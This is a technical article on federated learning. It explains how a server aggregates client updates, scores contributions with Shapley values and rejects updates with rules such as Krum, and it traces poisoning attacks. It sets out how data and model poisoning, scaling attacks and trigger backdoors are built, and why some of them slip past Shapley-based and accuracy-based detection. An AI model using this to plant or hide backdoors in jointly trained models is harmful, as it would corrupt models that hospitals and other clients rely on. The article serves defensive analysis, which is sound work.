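# Explaining Which Client Updates a Federated Server Accepts, and Tracing Adversarial Ones

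## How a federated server uses client updates, and three questions about them

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold and do not pool. Each party, called a client, trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the result to a server. The server combines these results into a global model and sends it out to clients again. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They worked at Google and were thinking of phones. People type passwords and private messages on their phones, so a company that wants to predict the next word has good reason not to collect what they type. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) report in *Decoding FL Defenses* that Google's keyboard, Apple's Siri and WeBank's credit-risk models all use the method.

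Clients can also be organisations. According to Khan and colleagues, a phone network can have from a few thousand to billions of clients, with a tiny fraction of them active at any moment. A federation of banks or hospitals has at most about a hundred members, and all of them take part in every round. Hospitals are the easier example because a reader can keep track of three of them.

### One training round

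Training proceeds in rounds, and each round has four steps.

1. The server picks the clients for the round and sends them the current global model, which is a long list of numbers (parameters) written $w_t$.
2. Each client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually in several passes, and ends up with a local model $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. The client sends the server its update, which is the change it made: $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
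4. The server combines the updates with an aggregation rule and adds the outcome to $w_t$.

McMahan and colleagues used a plain weighted average as the aggregation rule and called the procedure Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. A client with more data gets more weight:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples that the clients in the round hold. Their paper averages the local models instead of the changes, which gives the same result because the weights add up to one.

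Suppose three hospitals train a model that labels a scan "fracture", "tumour" or "neither". One of its parameters pushes the output towards "tumour" and starts the round at 0.50.

| Hospital | Scans | Weight | Update | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General hospital | 200 | 0.2 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Cancer centre | 300 | 0.3 | +0.20 | +0.06 |
| Trauma centre | 500 | 0.5 | −0.04 | −0.02 |

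The last column adds up to +0.06, so the parameter moves to 0.56. A real model repeats this sum for millions of parameters.

Whether averaging neural networks produces a good model can depend on their starting parameters. McMahan and colleagues trained two small networks on separate sets of 600 handwritten digits and averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg gives every client the same starting parameters in each round, which also makes it meaningful to compare clients' updates.

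The designers, McMahan and colleagues, wrote that updates "can (and should) be ephemeral", and that clients could send them through an anonymising network such as Tor because the average does not depend on who sent which update. But anyone who wants to explain a client's part in the model needs to know which client sent each update, and sometimes needs an archive of the updates.

### Why honest updates disagree

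Both centres trained honestly, but the cancer centre pushed the parameter up and the trauma centre pushed it down. Most scans at the cancer centre show tumours, so a model that tends to predict "tumour" makes fewer mistakes there. At the trauma centre the same tendency causes false alarms, so local training removes it. *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (European Union, 2025), a report by two data-protection authorities, gives this sort of imbalance as a reason for hospitals to federate, since some of them see few patients with the disease under study.

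Such data is usually called non-IID, meaning that the clients' datasets do not look like random draws from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues define it through the loss, the number that training tries to minimize. If the server assigned examples to clients at random, each client's loss $F_k(w)$ would equal the overall loss $f(w)$ on average. In the non-IID case, $F_k$ may be an arbitrarily bad approximation of $f$, so a change to the model that lowers one client's loss can raise the overall loss.

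This makes it hard to judge a client by its update. A hostile client that wanted the model to miss tumours would also push the parameter down, and could send the same −0.04 as an honest client. According to *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (a 2026 survey, not yet peer-reviewed), honest updates spread out as client data differ, until poisoned ones pass for legitimate outliers. The size of an update is also ambiguous. The European Union report cites work that treats a large parameter change as a sign of good training when data are IID, and other work that finds the reverse may hold when they are not.

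### What poisoning does to the global model

Poisoning means sending updates, or training on data, intended to damage or steer the global model. An untargeted attacker wants the model to do badly on every input. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls this availability poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It reports that such attacks work on federated models but usually require control of a large percentage of the clients, and that monitoring accuracy usually reveals the damage.

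A targeted attacker changes the model's predictions for a few inputs, such as one patient's scans, and leaves most others alone. A backdoor is a targeted attack activated by a trigger in the input. For example, the attacker trains the model to associate a small white square in the corner of a scan with the label "neither". The model then gives that label to every scan with the square and labels ordinary scans as before. Researchers measure the result by the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs that the model labels as the attacker wants.

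Khan and colleagues call targeted attacks much weaker than untargeted ones because they affect fewer inputs. That's fair as a measure of breadth, but I expect targeted attacks to be the bigger problem for the person running the server, because an accuracy monitor catches untargeted attacks and misses targeted ones. However, NIST notes that most backdoors fade if the compromised clients stop taking part regularly, so an attacker who wants a backdoor to last has to keep exposing poisoned updates to the server.

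Attackers also differ in what they tamper with. In data poisoning, the client corrupts its training examples, for instance by relabelling tumours as "neither", and then trains exactly as instructed. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself. Suppose an attacker controls the general hospital and wants the parameter to land on 0.30. The other two hospitals contribute +0.04 between them, so the attacker needs a weighted contribution of −0.24. Because the general hospital has a weight of 0.2, its update must be −1.20, six times as large as the biggest honest one. Altering the update directly gives the attacker a lot of control, but a crude alteration like this is easy to spot.

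Many attacks combine the two. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the scaling attack, in which a malicious client copies some of its training examples, adds the trigger to the copies, changes their labels, trains on them along with its original data, and multiplies the resulting update by a constant. A client that skips the multiplication has followed the training procedure exactly, so, as Jia and colleagues point out, a detector built to find departures from the procedure cannot catch it.

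NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world, and the documented cases it describes involve a chatbot, an email spam filter and a malware-scanning service, none of which was a federated system. The evidence on federated poisoning comes from experiments in which researchers added the attackers themselves.

### Three questions about a client

*How much did this client contribute?* A server can ask this after every round, or once at the end, to decide which clients to keep or reward. In the basic test, which the European Union report calls "model utility", the server adds the client's parameters to the central model, measures the model again, and checks whether it improved. The server must have the individual updates and a utility function, which is a measure of model quality such as accuracy on a validation set. The result is a contribution score.

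Such a score compares the actual model with the one the server would have built without this client, and it is correct if the second model is better or worse by the stated amount. For a single round, the server can build that second model and check. For a whole training run, it would have to train again, because removing a client in round 3 changes what every other client does in round 4. The score also depends on which other clients are present for the comparison. The Shapley value deals with this by averaging over all orders in which the clients could join. The score depends on the validation set too. If that set contains no fractures, even a correctly calculated score will make the trauma centre look useless.

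The European Union report goes further and infers that if a client's update improves the model, the client trained on good data. This inference is unreliable where someone may be attacking. A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy intact, so a client can improve the model on the validation set and plant a trigger in the same update.

*Why was this update rejected?* This question arises during aggregation. To answer it, the server needs the update, what it compared the update with (the other updates, or a reference computed from a small dataset of its own) and the threshold it applied. Rejection can also be partial. In the scheme of Khan and colleagues, some rules discard a whole update, some discard only extreme values parameter by parameter, and others keep the update but shrink it or give it less weight. The answer should therefore state how much of the update the server kept.

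This question is the easiest of the three to check. An answer is true if the server can rerun the rule on the same inputs and get the same decision, and if changing the stated reason would have changed the decision. For example, "Your update was too far from the others" is false if the update would have failed another test anyway.

*Which client caused this error?* This question usually comes up after deployment, when somebody has found an input that the model gets wrong. To answer it, the server needs that input, the wrong label and a record of the training. Jia and colleagues have the server store the global model and the clients' updates from selected rounds, which they call check points. Storing only selected rounds saves a lot of space. One of the networks in McMahan and colleagues' experiments, small by current standards, has 1,663,370 parameters, or about 6.7 megabytes at four bytes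 each. Keeping every update from 100 clients over 1,000 rounds would take about 665 gigabytes.

The answer is true if the model would have labelled the input correctly without that client's updates. Retraining the model once per client to check this is impractical, so methods estimate the effect from the stored updates, and the estimate can be wrong. It is also a mistake to assume that a client that caused an error is an attacker. Jia and colleagues found that honest clients with many examples of the attacker's chosen label also score high as causes of the error, because they taught the model to give that label often. Naming the trauma centre as a cause of wrong "fracture" labels could therefore be accurate without being evidence of bad faith.

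### Explaining the rule and explaining the client

Suppose the server rejects any update that lies more than 0.12 from the median of the round. The median of the three hospitals' updates is +0.10, and the trauma centre's −0.04 lies 0.14 away, so the server drops it. The server then rescales the remaining weights to 0.4 and 0.6, which moves the parameter to 0.66 instead of 0.56, and the model leans further towards "tumour". The server can explain its decision completely and accurately by reporting that the distance was 0.14 and the limit was 0.12, but the administrator cannot tell from this whether the trauma centre is hostile or merely treats different patients.

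An explanation of the rule accounts for the server's decision, while an explanation of the client accounts for why the update looks as it does and needs evidence about the client's data or training, which the server never sees directly. Feature attribution methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM can provide indirect evidence by scoring how much each part of an input moved the model's output. Suppose the server rebuilds a client's local model, runs it on a scan and finds that a white square in the corner accounts for most of the output. This is evidence about what the client trained on, but it doesn't show who put the squares there, since a hospital whose scanner stamps a mark on every image could produce a similar result.

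An explanation can describe the server's rule correctly even when the verdict on the client is wrong, so researchers evaluate the verdicts separately. The false positive rate is the share of honest clients that a method wrongly flags as malicious, and the false negative rate is the share of malicious clients that it misses. Khan and colleagues describe a common benchmark with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. If a method flags 16 of the malicious clients and 8 of the honest ones, its false negative rate is 20%, its false positive rate is 10%, and two-thirds of its flags are correct. If only one client in the hundred is malicious, the same rates produce about ten false flags and at most one correct one. With non-IID data, the false flags are also unlikely to be random, because a trauma centre that looks odd this month will probably look odd next month too.

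All this assumes the server is honest. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* stresses that a malicious server could discard honest updates or send different global models to different clients, and the clients would have no way to check.

### Secure aggregation

Keeping individual updates from the server helps protect clients' privacy. *DisAgg* (2026), a paper on making this protection more efficient, notes that even a server that follows the rules can inspect each update and may infer private information from it. McMahan and colleagues give the example of a simple model that counts words, where the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words a person typed.

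Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. *DisAgg* credits this guarantee to work by Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes masking as the structure that many later protocols share. In the simplest form of masking, each pair of clients agrees on a secret number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If the general hospital shares 7 with the cancer centre and 3 with the trauma centre, and the latter two share 4, the general hospital sends 0.02 + 7 + 3 = 10.02, the cancer centre sends 0.06 − 7 + 4 = −2.94, and the trauma centre sends −0.02 − 3 − 4 = −7.02. None of these numbers reveals the client's update, but they add up to 0.06, the correct total. Real protocols do the arithmetic modulo a large number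 and have to handle clients that drop out halfway.

A server that sees only the total cannot compute one hospital's contribution score, compare its update with a threshold or trace an error back to it. *CQSA* (2026), which proposes a clustered form of secure aggregation, acknowledges that hiding updates limits the server's ability to detect misbehaving clients. Some newer protocols restore part of the server's ability to check updates by making each client prove, without revealing its update, that the update meets agreed conditions. The survey on poisoning describes such evidence-producing designs as attractive among organisations but potentially burdensome across large numbers of phones, because proofs and logs require communication, storage and computing time.

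## Scoring each client's contribution with the Shapley value

A server that can see individual updates can build a model from any group of clients and measure how good it is. The result is $v(S)$, where $S$ is the group and $v$ is the utility function. A contribution score combines these measurements into one number per client. The most common choice is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings among its members. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) calls it a standard metric in federated learning. SHAP applies the same idea to the parts of an input instead of to clients.

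### Two formulas and an example

The simplest score is leave-one-out. With $N$ for the full set of $n$ clients, it is the utility the model loses when client $i$ drops out:

$$\text{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value tests the client against every possible group of the others:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

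If the clients join one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ have joined before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in utility when $i$ joins, taken over all joining orders.

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, train a model, and the server measures these accuracies in percent:

| Group | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
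|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 10 | 60 | 60 | 20 | 70 | 50 | 50 | 66 |

The three clients can join in six orders. In the order A, B, C, accuracy goes from 10 to 60 to 70 to 66, so A gets 50, B gets 10 and C gets −4.

| Joining order | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 50 | 10 | −4 | 56 |
| A, C, B | 50 | 16 | −10 | 56 |
| B, A, C | 10 | 50 | −4 | 56 |
| B, C, A | 16 | 50 | −10 | 56 |
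| C, A, B | 30 | 16 | 10 | 56 |
| C, B, A | 16 | 30 | 10 | 56 |
| **Shapley value (average)** | 28.67 | 28.67 | −1.33 | 56 |
| **Leave-one-out** | 16 | 16 | −4 | 28 |

Every order starts at 10 and ends at 66, so the gains in each row add up to 56, and so do their averages. The leave-one-out scores use only a client's gain when it joins last. A's 16 comes from the orders that end with A, and B's 16 from the orders that end with B. Because these gains come from different orders, they need not add up to 56.

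The missing 28 points come mostly from overlap between A and B. Either one alone takes the model from 10 to 60, and adding the other contributes only 10 more. Leave-one-out removes each while the other is still present, so neither gets credit for what both can provide. In the extreme case, where two clients hold the same data and one copy is enough, both score zero.

Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, justify the Shapley value by its properties, which no other scoring rule has in combination:

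- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the total gain, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$.
- **Symmetry:** two clients that make the same difference to every group get the same score, as A and B do here.
- **Null player:** a client that never changes the utility of any group scores zero.
- **Additivity:** if the utility is a sum of two measures, a client's score is the sum of its scores on each.

Leave-one-out has the last three properties but lacks efficiency. This is a serious defect when the scores are used to divide money among clients, but less serious when they are used only to choose which clients to inspect.

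### Recombining updates instead of retraining

Computing $v(S)$ as defined requires the server to train a separate model for every group of clients, which Yin, Guo and Qin (2024), in *DPVS-Shapley*, describe as extremely time-consuming. Wang and colleagues also object that the classical Shapley value assumes the order in which data arrive does not affect the model, whereas federated clients take part in different rounds, and a client in round 1 starts from a much worse model than a client in round 40.

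Their solution, the federated Shapley value, scores each round separately. The server already has the global model $w_t$ and the updates of the clients it selected for the round, $I_t$. For any group $S$ of these clients, it averages their updates, adds the average to $w_t$ and measures the resulting model on its validation set. Writing $v_t(S)$ for that measurement, the score is

$$s_t(i) = \frac{1}{|I_t|} \sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big[v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)\big], \qquad s(i) = \sum_t s_t(i)$$

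A client scores zero for any round it sits out. Clients train once, as usual, and send nothing extra. The scores in each round add up to that round's improvement, and the scores over the whole run add up to the total improvement. The server cannot compute these scores under secure aggregation, and *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) points out that clients would then have to report their own leave-one-out scores.

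With this shortcut, the score measures how useful a client's updates were in the run that took place. Retraining without the client could give a different score, because leaving it out of one round doesn't undo the effect of its updates in earlier rounds.

Luck in the selection of clients also affects the score. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) illustrates this with ten clients, two of which hold the same dataset. If the server selects one of these two more often, or in better rounds, their total scores diverge. This goes against the intent of the symmetry property, even though each round satisfies it. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a remedy called the completed federated Shapley value, which puts the measurements in a large table and estimates the missing entries from those the server has.

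Timing has a similar effect. Wang and colleagues found that clients from early rounds get inflated scores because the model improves less in each round as it approaches its final accuracy. When they rescaled each round's scores to a common size, bad clients became much easier to pick out. But the rescaled scores no longer add up to the total gain, so a server that wants both fair payment and good detection may need two sets of scores.

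### The number of groups

Recombining reduces the compute needed for each measurement but not the number of measurements. With $n$ clients there are $2^n$ groups: 8 for three clients, 1,024 for ten, about a million for twenty, and more than $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

The usual way out is to sample joining orders at random and average over the sample. Wang and colleagues give a worst-case guarantee for this. To get every score in a round of $m$ clients within $\epsilon$ of the true value with probability $1-\delta$, the server needs

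$$m \cdot \frac{2r^2}{\epsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

measurements, where $r$ is the range of the utility. For accuracy between 0 and 1, an error of 0.05 and a probability of 95%, this comes to about 48,000 measurements for ten clients, when the exact calculation takes only 1,024. For twenty clients it comes to about 107,000, a tenth of the exact cost. The guarantee is therefore no help in small rounds, and in practice researchers draw far fewer samples than it demands and accept the noise.

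One way to reduce that noise with little extra computation is to pair each sampled order with its reverse, as *FedSV* (Otmani, El-Azouzi and Labatut, 2025) does, so that a client that joins early in one joins late in the other. In the example, A's gain in a single order ranges from 10 to 50, but its average over an order and its reverse is always either 20 or 33.

Yin and colleagues instead make each measurement faster by shrinking the validation set. They call an example simple if the model has classified it correctly in all of the last several rounds. Simple examples made up about 30% to over 90% of the validation set, depending on the dataset. Their server tests every model on the difficult examples and a sample of the simple ones, and counts the rest as correct. This is reasonable when all clients are honest but riskier when one is an attacker, because an update that broke only the skipped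 examples would look harmless.

### Owen sampling

KhademSohi, Hemmati and colleagues (2025), in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning*, sample groups using a formula that Owen published in 1972. They call their system FedOwen. Fix a probability $q$ and let every other client enter the group $S$ independently with that probability. Then the Shapley value is the client's expected gain, averaged over all values of $q$:

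$$\phi_j = \int_0^1 e_j(q)\,dq, \qquad e_j(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

For client C in the example, the group is empty with probability $(1-q)^2$, contains one other client with probability $2q(1-q)$ and contains both others with probability $q^2$. C's gains in these cases are 10, −10 and −4. Each of the three probabilities integrates to one third, so the result is $(10-10-4)/3 = -1.33$, as before.

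A server cannot try every $q$, so it uses a few equally spaced levels and draws some groups at each. The main experiments used two levels, $q = 0.5$ and $q = 1$. In the example, that gives C −3.75 and A 21.25, however many groups the server draws, because the levels favour large groups over small ones. The paper proves that the estimate converges to the Shapley value as the number of levels grows, which is true, but two is a long way from that limit. (The published pseudocode adds the sampled clients one by one and would give different numbers. With two levels it doesn't recover the Shapley value either.)

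FedOwen also saves work by truncation. While adding clients one at a time, the server stops once the gain still available falls below a small tolerance. This biases the estimate in the example, although KhademSohi and colleagues argue that truncation leaves it unbiased. After A and B have joined, accuracy is 70, already above the final 66, so the server stops before adding C. C's −4 becomes 0 in the two orders where it joins last, and its Shapley value rises from −1.33 to 0. Truncation assumes that clients added late have little effect, which is a risky assumption when the goal is to find harmful clients.

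The server usually picks clients with high scores, with a bonus for those it has rarely picked, but 10% of the time it picks at random. It also gives clients with higher scores more weight in the average. KhademSohi and colleagues tested the system on five image datasets with 100 clients, ten per round, for 100 rounds. They ran the competing scoring methods inside the same system with the same number of measurements, so the comparison is fair.

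FedOwen had the highest final accuracy in 28 of 30 settings. With the most unequal data split on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, it reached 69.8%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary order sampling and 60.0% for FedAvg. The paper's claimed improvement of "up to 23%" must be relative, since no gap in its results exceeds 14 percentage points. FedOwen's lead over ordinary order sampling was below two points in 25 of the 30 settings, including two where it scored lower.

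These gains in model accuracy are modest, and they don't show whether FedOwen's scores are closer to the true Shapley values, since a biased score may still pick good clients. The time saved is clearer. One round of scoring ten clients took about 0.2 seconds for 40 measurements. At that rate, the exact calculation would take about five seconds for ten clients, which would be practical for a federation of ten hospitals, but nearly an hour and a half for twenty.

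### Trajectory Shapley values

Kuznetsov and Wang (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value*, still sample orders but change what the server measures. In each round the server trains the global model for a few steps on its own validation data, which produces a reference update $\Delta_{\text{val}}$. A group of clients then gets a high utility if the average of its updates, $\Delta_S$, lies close to the reference:

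$$v_t(S) = \left(1 + \frac{\lVert \Delta_S - \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{val}} \rVert^2}\right)^{-1}$$

A small constant replaces the denominator when the reference update is almost zero. A perfect match scores 1, and sending no update scores 0.5. The server computes Shapley values from this utility, sums each client's values over the rounds, and uses the total as that client's weight in the average. A client with a negative total gets a weight of zero.

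In the first section's example, three hospitals sent updates to one parameter of +0.10 (general hospital), +0.20 (cancer centre) and −0.04 (trauma centre). If the reference is +0.10, the trauma centre's update alone has a utility of 0.34, which is worse than making no update. Averaging it with the cancer centre's update gives +0.08, which raises utility from 0.50 for the cancer centre alone to 0.96 for the pair. The trauma centre's Shapley value for the round is +0.03, because its update offsets the cancer centre's overly large one. If the validation set contained more tumours and the reference were +0.20, the same honest update would score −0.17. A run of such rounds would reduce the trauma centre's weight to zero.

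The experiment used CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with 100 clients and 500 rounds. In the first setting, 50 clients had IID data, 30 had non-IID data and 20 were malicious. In the second, the numbers were 25, 25 and 50. The malicious clients shifted every label to another class by a fixed rule. The server selected ten clients per round, sampled 20 joining orders and used a validation set of 500 images. In both settings, the method finished with higher accuracy and lower loss than FedAvg, leave-one-out weighting and a method based on the direction of updates.

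In the first setting, all 20 malicious clients ended with a weight of zero, but so did many of the honest non-IID clients. If an administrator treated every client with zero weight as malicious, the false negative rate would be 0%, but the false positives would largely be hospitals with unusual patients. Leave-one-out gave the malicious clients small, mostly positive weights, but it gave most of the honest clients, IID and non-IID, an appreciable share. The method that produced the more accurate model isn't obviously the better one for deciding which client to investigate.

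### Scores as poisoning detectors

Shifting every label is a crude attack, and it damages exactly what a clean validation set measures. A backdoor does not.

The symmetry property then helps the attacker. Suppose a hospital trains honestly on its scans but also plants the white-square trigger, and no scan in the validation set has a white square. If adding its update to any group of clients changes clean accuracy exactly as an honest update would, the two updates must get the same score by symmetry. If its update affects only scans with the square, the null player property gives it a score of zero, the same as a client that did nothing. A more accurate approximation would not reveal the trigger, because the exact Shapley value also depends only on clean accuracy.

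However, Wang and colleagues did catch backdoors this way. In their test, attackers controlled 30% of the clients. The backdoor trigger was a pixel pattern on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and striped walls in the background on CIFAR-10. The server checked clients from the lowest score up, and it found compromised clients sooner with the federated Shapley value than with leave-one-out. This probably worked because backdoor images made up 20 of the 64 images in each of the attackers' training batches, enough to reduce their ordinary accuracy and so lower their scores. An attacker who mixed in fewer would be harder to detect, and there is no reason to expect the score to reveal a backdoor that barely affects ordinary accuracy.

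In the non-IID version of the same test, some honest clients scored as low as the compromised ones, which made the two groups harder to separate. An earlier paper, *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), found a similar problem with plain accuracy checks. The checks missed backdoors in image models, and honest clients with unbalanced data often submitted very inaccurate updates.

Otmani and colleagues built a complete defence on Shapley scores. Their server keeps a running score for each client and, if the scores split into two clusters, drops the clients in the lower one. They tested it on MNIST with 20 clients, 4 to 10 of them malicious, and each client held only three of the ten digits. Accuracy stayed close to that of a run without attackers even when half the clients were malicious. Rules that rely on an honest majority tend to fail at that level, but a score based on a validation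 set doesn't need one. However, they present results only for sign flipping, in which malicious clients reverse the sign of every parameter and wreck the model's accuracy. They say the results for backdoors are qualitatively similar but give no numbers, so that claim deserves little weight.

Honest clients with rare data have the opposite problem. Suppose 5 of the 100 scans in a validation set show fractures. Adding the trauma centre's update makes the model get four more fractures right and five more tumours wrong, so its marginal effect is −1 point. If 20 of the scans showed fractures instead and the error rates stayed the same, the same update would have a marginal effect of about +12 points.

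*Is Shapley Value fair?* (2021) calls clients who alone hold most of a class's data "Mavericks" and proves that they get low scores early in training. When the server used Shapley values to choose clients, the model learned slowly and did not clearly outperform one trained with randomly chosen clients. The low early scores are a problem for detecting poisoning during training, because a strict server would be most inclined to remove Mavericks in the early rounds.

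A client's score can be split into one part per class, because overall accuracy is a weighted sum of the accuracies on each class and Shapley values are additive. The trauma centre's −1 would then become +4 on fractures and −5 on tumours, so an administrator could see where its update helps and where it hurts. *Maverick-Aware Shapley Valuation for Client Selection in Federated Learning* (2024) uses class-wise Shapley values to choose clients. The server still needs some validation examples of every class it wants to score. The method also doesn't help with backdoors, because their triggers are not a class.

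### Replacing accuracy with another utility function

Since the Shapley formula accepts any utility function, a server could measure something other than accuracy. Pejo (2026), in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, tried three alternatives:

- **Fairness** is one minus the gap between how often the model gives a chosen label to a sensitive group and how often it gives it to everyone else.
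- **Reliability** is the share of predictions that stay the same when random noise is added to the input.
- **Resilience** is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct when an attacker adjusts them to fool the model.

Pejo trained models on census records (ADULT), photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB), with 4 or 20 clients, for ten rounds, and repeated each experiment five times. He left the first round out of the scores because its huge improvement would have swamped the rest. He then ranked the clients by their accuracy scores and by each alternative, and compared the rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. These are the correlations with the accuracy ranking for non-IID clients, using an approximation of the Shapley value called GTG-Shapley:

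| Dataset | Clients | Fairness | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADULT | 4 | −0.16 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| ADULT | 20 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | −0.10 | −0.32 | −0.39 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| IMDB | 4 | – | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| IMDB | 20 | – | −0.02 | −0.01 |

Pejo concludes that the rankings are largely independent and that correlations above 0.1 in size are the exception. When the IID experiments are included, 11 of the 32 correlations exceed 0.1 in size, all of them in experiments with four clients. On the photographs, the clients that contributed most to accuracy tended to contribute least to resilience. This is consistent with the model's reliability and resilience, which fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3 as its accuracy rose.

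The near-zero values for 20 clients are harder to interpret. The rankings could be unrelated because accuracy and fairness are separate qualities, or because the scores are mostly noise, and Pejo reports that most of the scores vary a lot. Comparing the accuracy rankings from two separate runs would help distinguish these explanations. Still, the study shows that an accuracy score is a poor substitute for the other three. It also found that GTG-Shapley and leave-one-out sometimes disagree about the same clients under the same utility function.

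None of Pejo's measures would reliably reveal a backdoor. Resilience comes closest, but it tests small changes that an attacker computes separately for each input, whereas a backdoor responds to one fixed trigger. The ideal utility function would be one minus the attack success rate, but the server would need the trigger to compute it, and with the trigger it would hardly need a contribution score to detect the backdoor. GTG-Shapley also skips rounds in which the global model barely improves, so an attacker who waited for such rounds would get no score for them.

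### How much the scores vary

Sampling can change the sign of a score. In the three-client example, C's true value is −1.33, but a single random order gives −4, −10 or +10 with equal probability. Averaging a random order with its reverse gives −10 a third of the time and +3 otherwise, so a server that drew one pair would probably conclude that C had helped.

Averaging over many rounds reduces this error. In Kuznetsov and Wang's experiment, a client took part in about 50 of the 500 rounds, with 20 sampled orders each time, but by round 20 it would have taken part only about twice. An administrator who acts early therefore has to rely on the noisiest scores, and a fixed cut-off at zero will misjudge clients whose scores are near zero.

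Shapley scores can also vary with the aggregation rule, and more sampling can't remove that variation. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) compares scores for the same clients, data and model under different aggregation rules, and finds that a client's reward can differ greatly between rules. The paper notes that clients would struggle to agree on a rule if several produced equally good models but rewarded them differently. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) studies both the effect of the aggregation rule and deliberate manipulation of the scores by clients.

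*FedRandom* (2026) treats the scores from different aggregation rules as noisy samples of one underlying contribution and averages them. This should make the scores steadier, but it makes them more accurate only if the errors differ from rule to rule and cancel out. Errors caused by an unrepresentative validation set don't differ in this way, so averaging doesn't remove them.

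## Rejecting updates by distance, similarity or consistency

To compute contribution scores, the server has to build and test many models in every round. Most defences against poisoning need less computation because the aggregation rule works directly on the updates. Four such rules recur in later work as building blocks or baselines. Krum measures how far an update lies from its nearest neighbours. FLTrust compares an update's direction with that of an update computed on trusted data. FLAME groups clients by the direction of their updates and adds noise. FLDetector checks whether a client's updates are consistent from round to round. Each rule produces a number that the server can give as its reason for rejecting an update.

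### Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, studied training in which up to $f$ of the $n$ clients are Byzantine, meaning they may send anything. No weighted average tolerates even one such client. Two attackers working together can also defeat a server that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. One sends an enormous update that pulls the average of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that average, which has the smallest total.

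Krum avoids this by ignoring distant updates. The score of client $i$ is

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates closest to $\Delta_i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score and discards the rest. An attacker can still win, but only by sending an update that lies close to honest ones, which limits the damage.

If five clients send updates to two parameters and the server allows for one attacker, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to two neighbours.

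| Client | Update | Nearest two (squared distance) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | client 2 (0.01), client 4 (0.01) | 0.02 |
| 2 | (1.1, 0) | client 1 (0.01), client 4 (0.02) | 0.03 |
| 3 | (0.9, 0.1) | client 4 (0.01), client 1 (0.02) | 0.03 |
| 4 | (1, 0.1) | client 1 (0.01), client 3 (0.01) | 0.02 |
| 5 | (0, 1) | client 3 (1.62), client 4 (1.81) | 3.43 |

Clients 1 and 4 tie. Krum breaks ties in favour of the lower client number, so it uses client 1's update and rejects client 4's only because client 4 comes later in the list.

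Multi-Krum discards fewer updates than Krum because it averages several low-scoring ones. If the server keeps four, it drops only client 5 and gets (1.00, 0.05), whereas a plain average of all five would be (0.80, 0.24). Blanchard and colleagues left open whether this version, which computes the scores once and keeps the updates with the lowest, is robust. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves a robustness property for a variant that counts one more neighbour. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) give what they describe as the first robustness proof for Multi-Krum itself. They say practitioners often prefer it to Krum.

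The 2017 guarantee for Krum needs more than $2f+2$ clients. It also assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient $g$, the direction in which the overall loss changes fastest. Their typical distance from $g$ must be less than $\lVert g \rVert / \eta$, where

$$\eta(n,f) = \sqrt{2\left(n-f+\frac{f(n-f-2)+f^2(n-f-1)}{n-2f-2}\right)}$$

For five clients and one attacker, $\eta$ is about 4.2, so honest updates may differ from the gradient by up to 24% of its length. For the common benchmark of 100 clients with 20 attackers, the limit is 2.8%. These figures are probably pessimistic, because Bareilles and colleagues have since improved the bounds on Krum. However, the assumption of a single distribution does not hold for non-IID clients.

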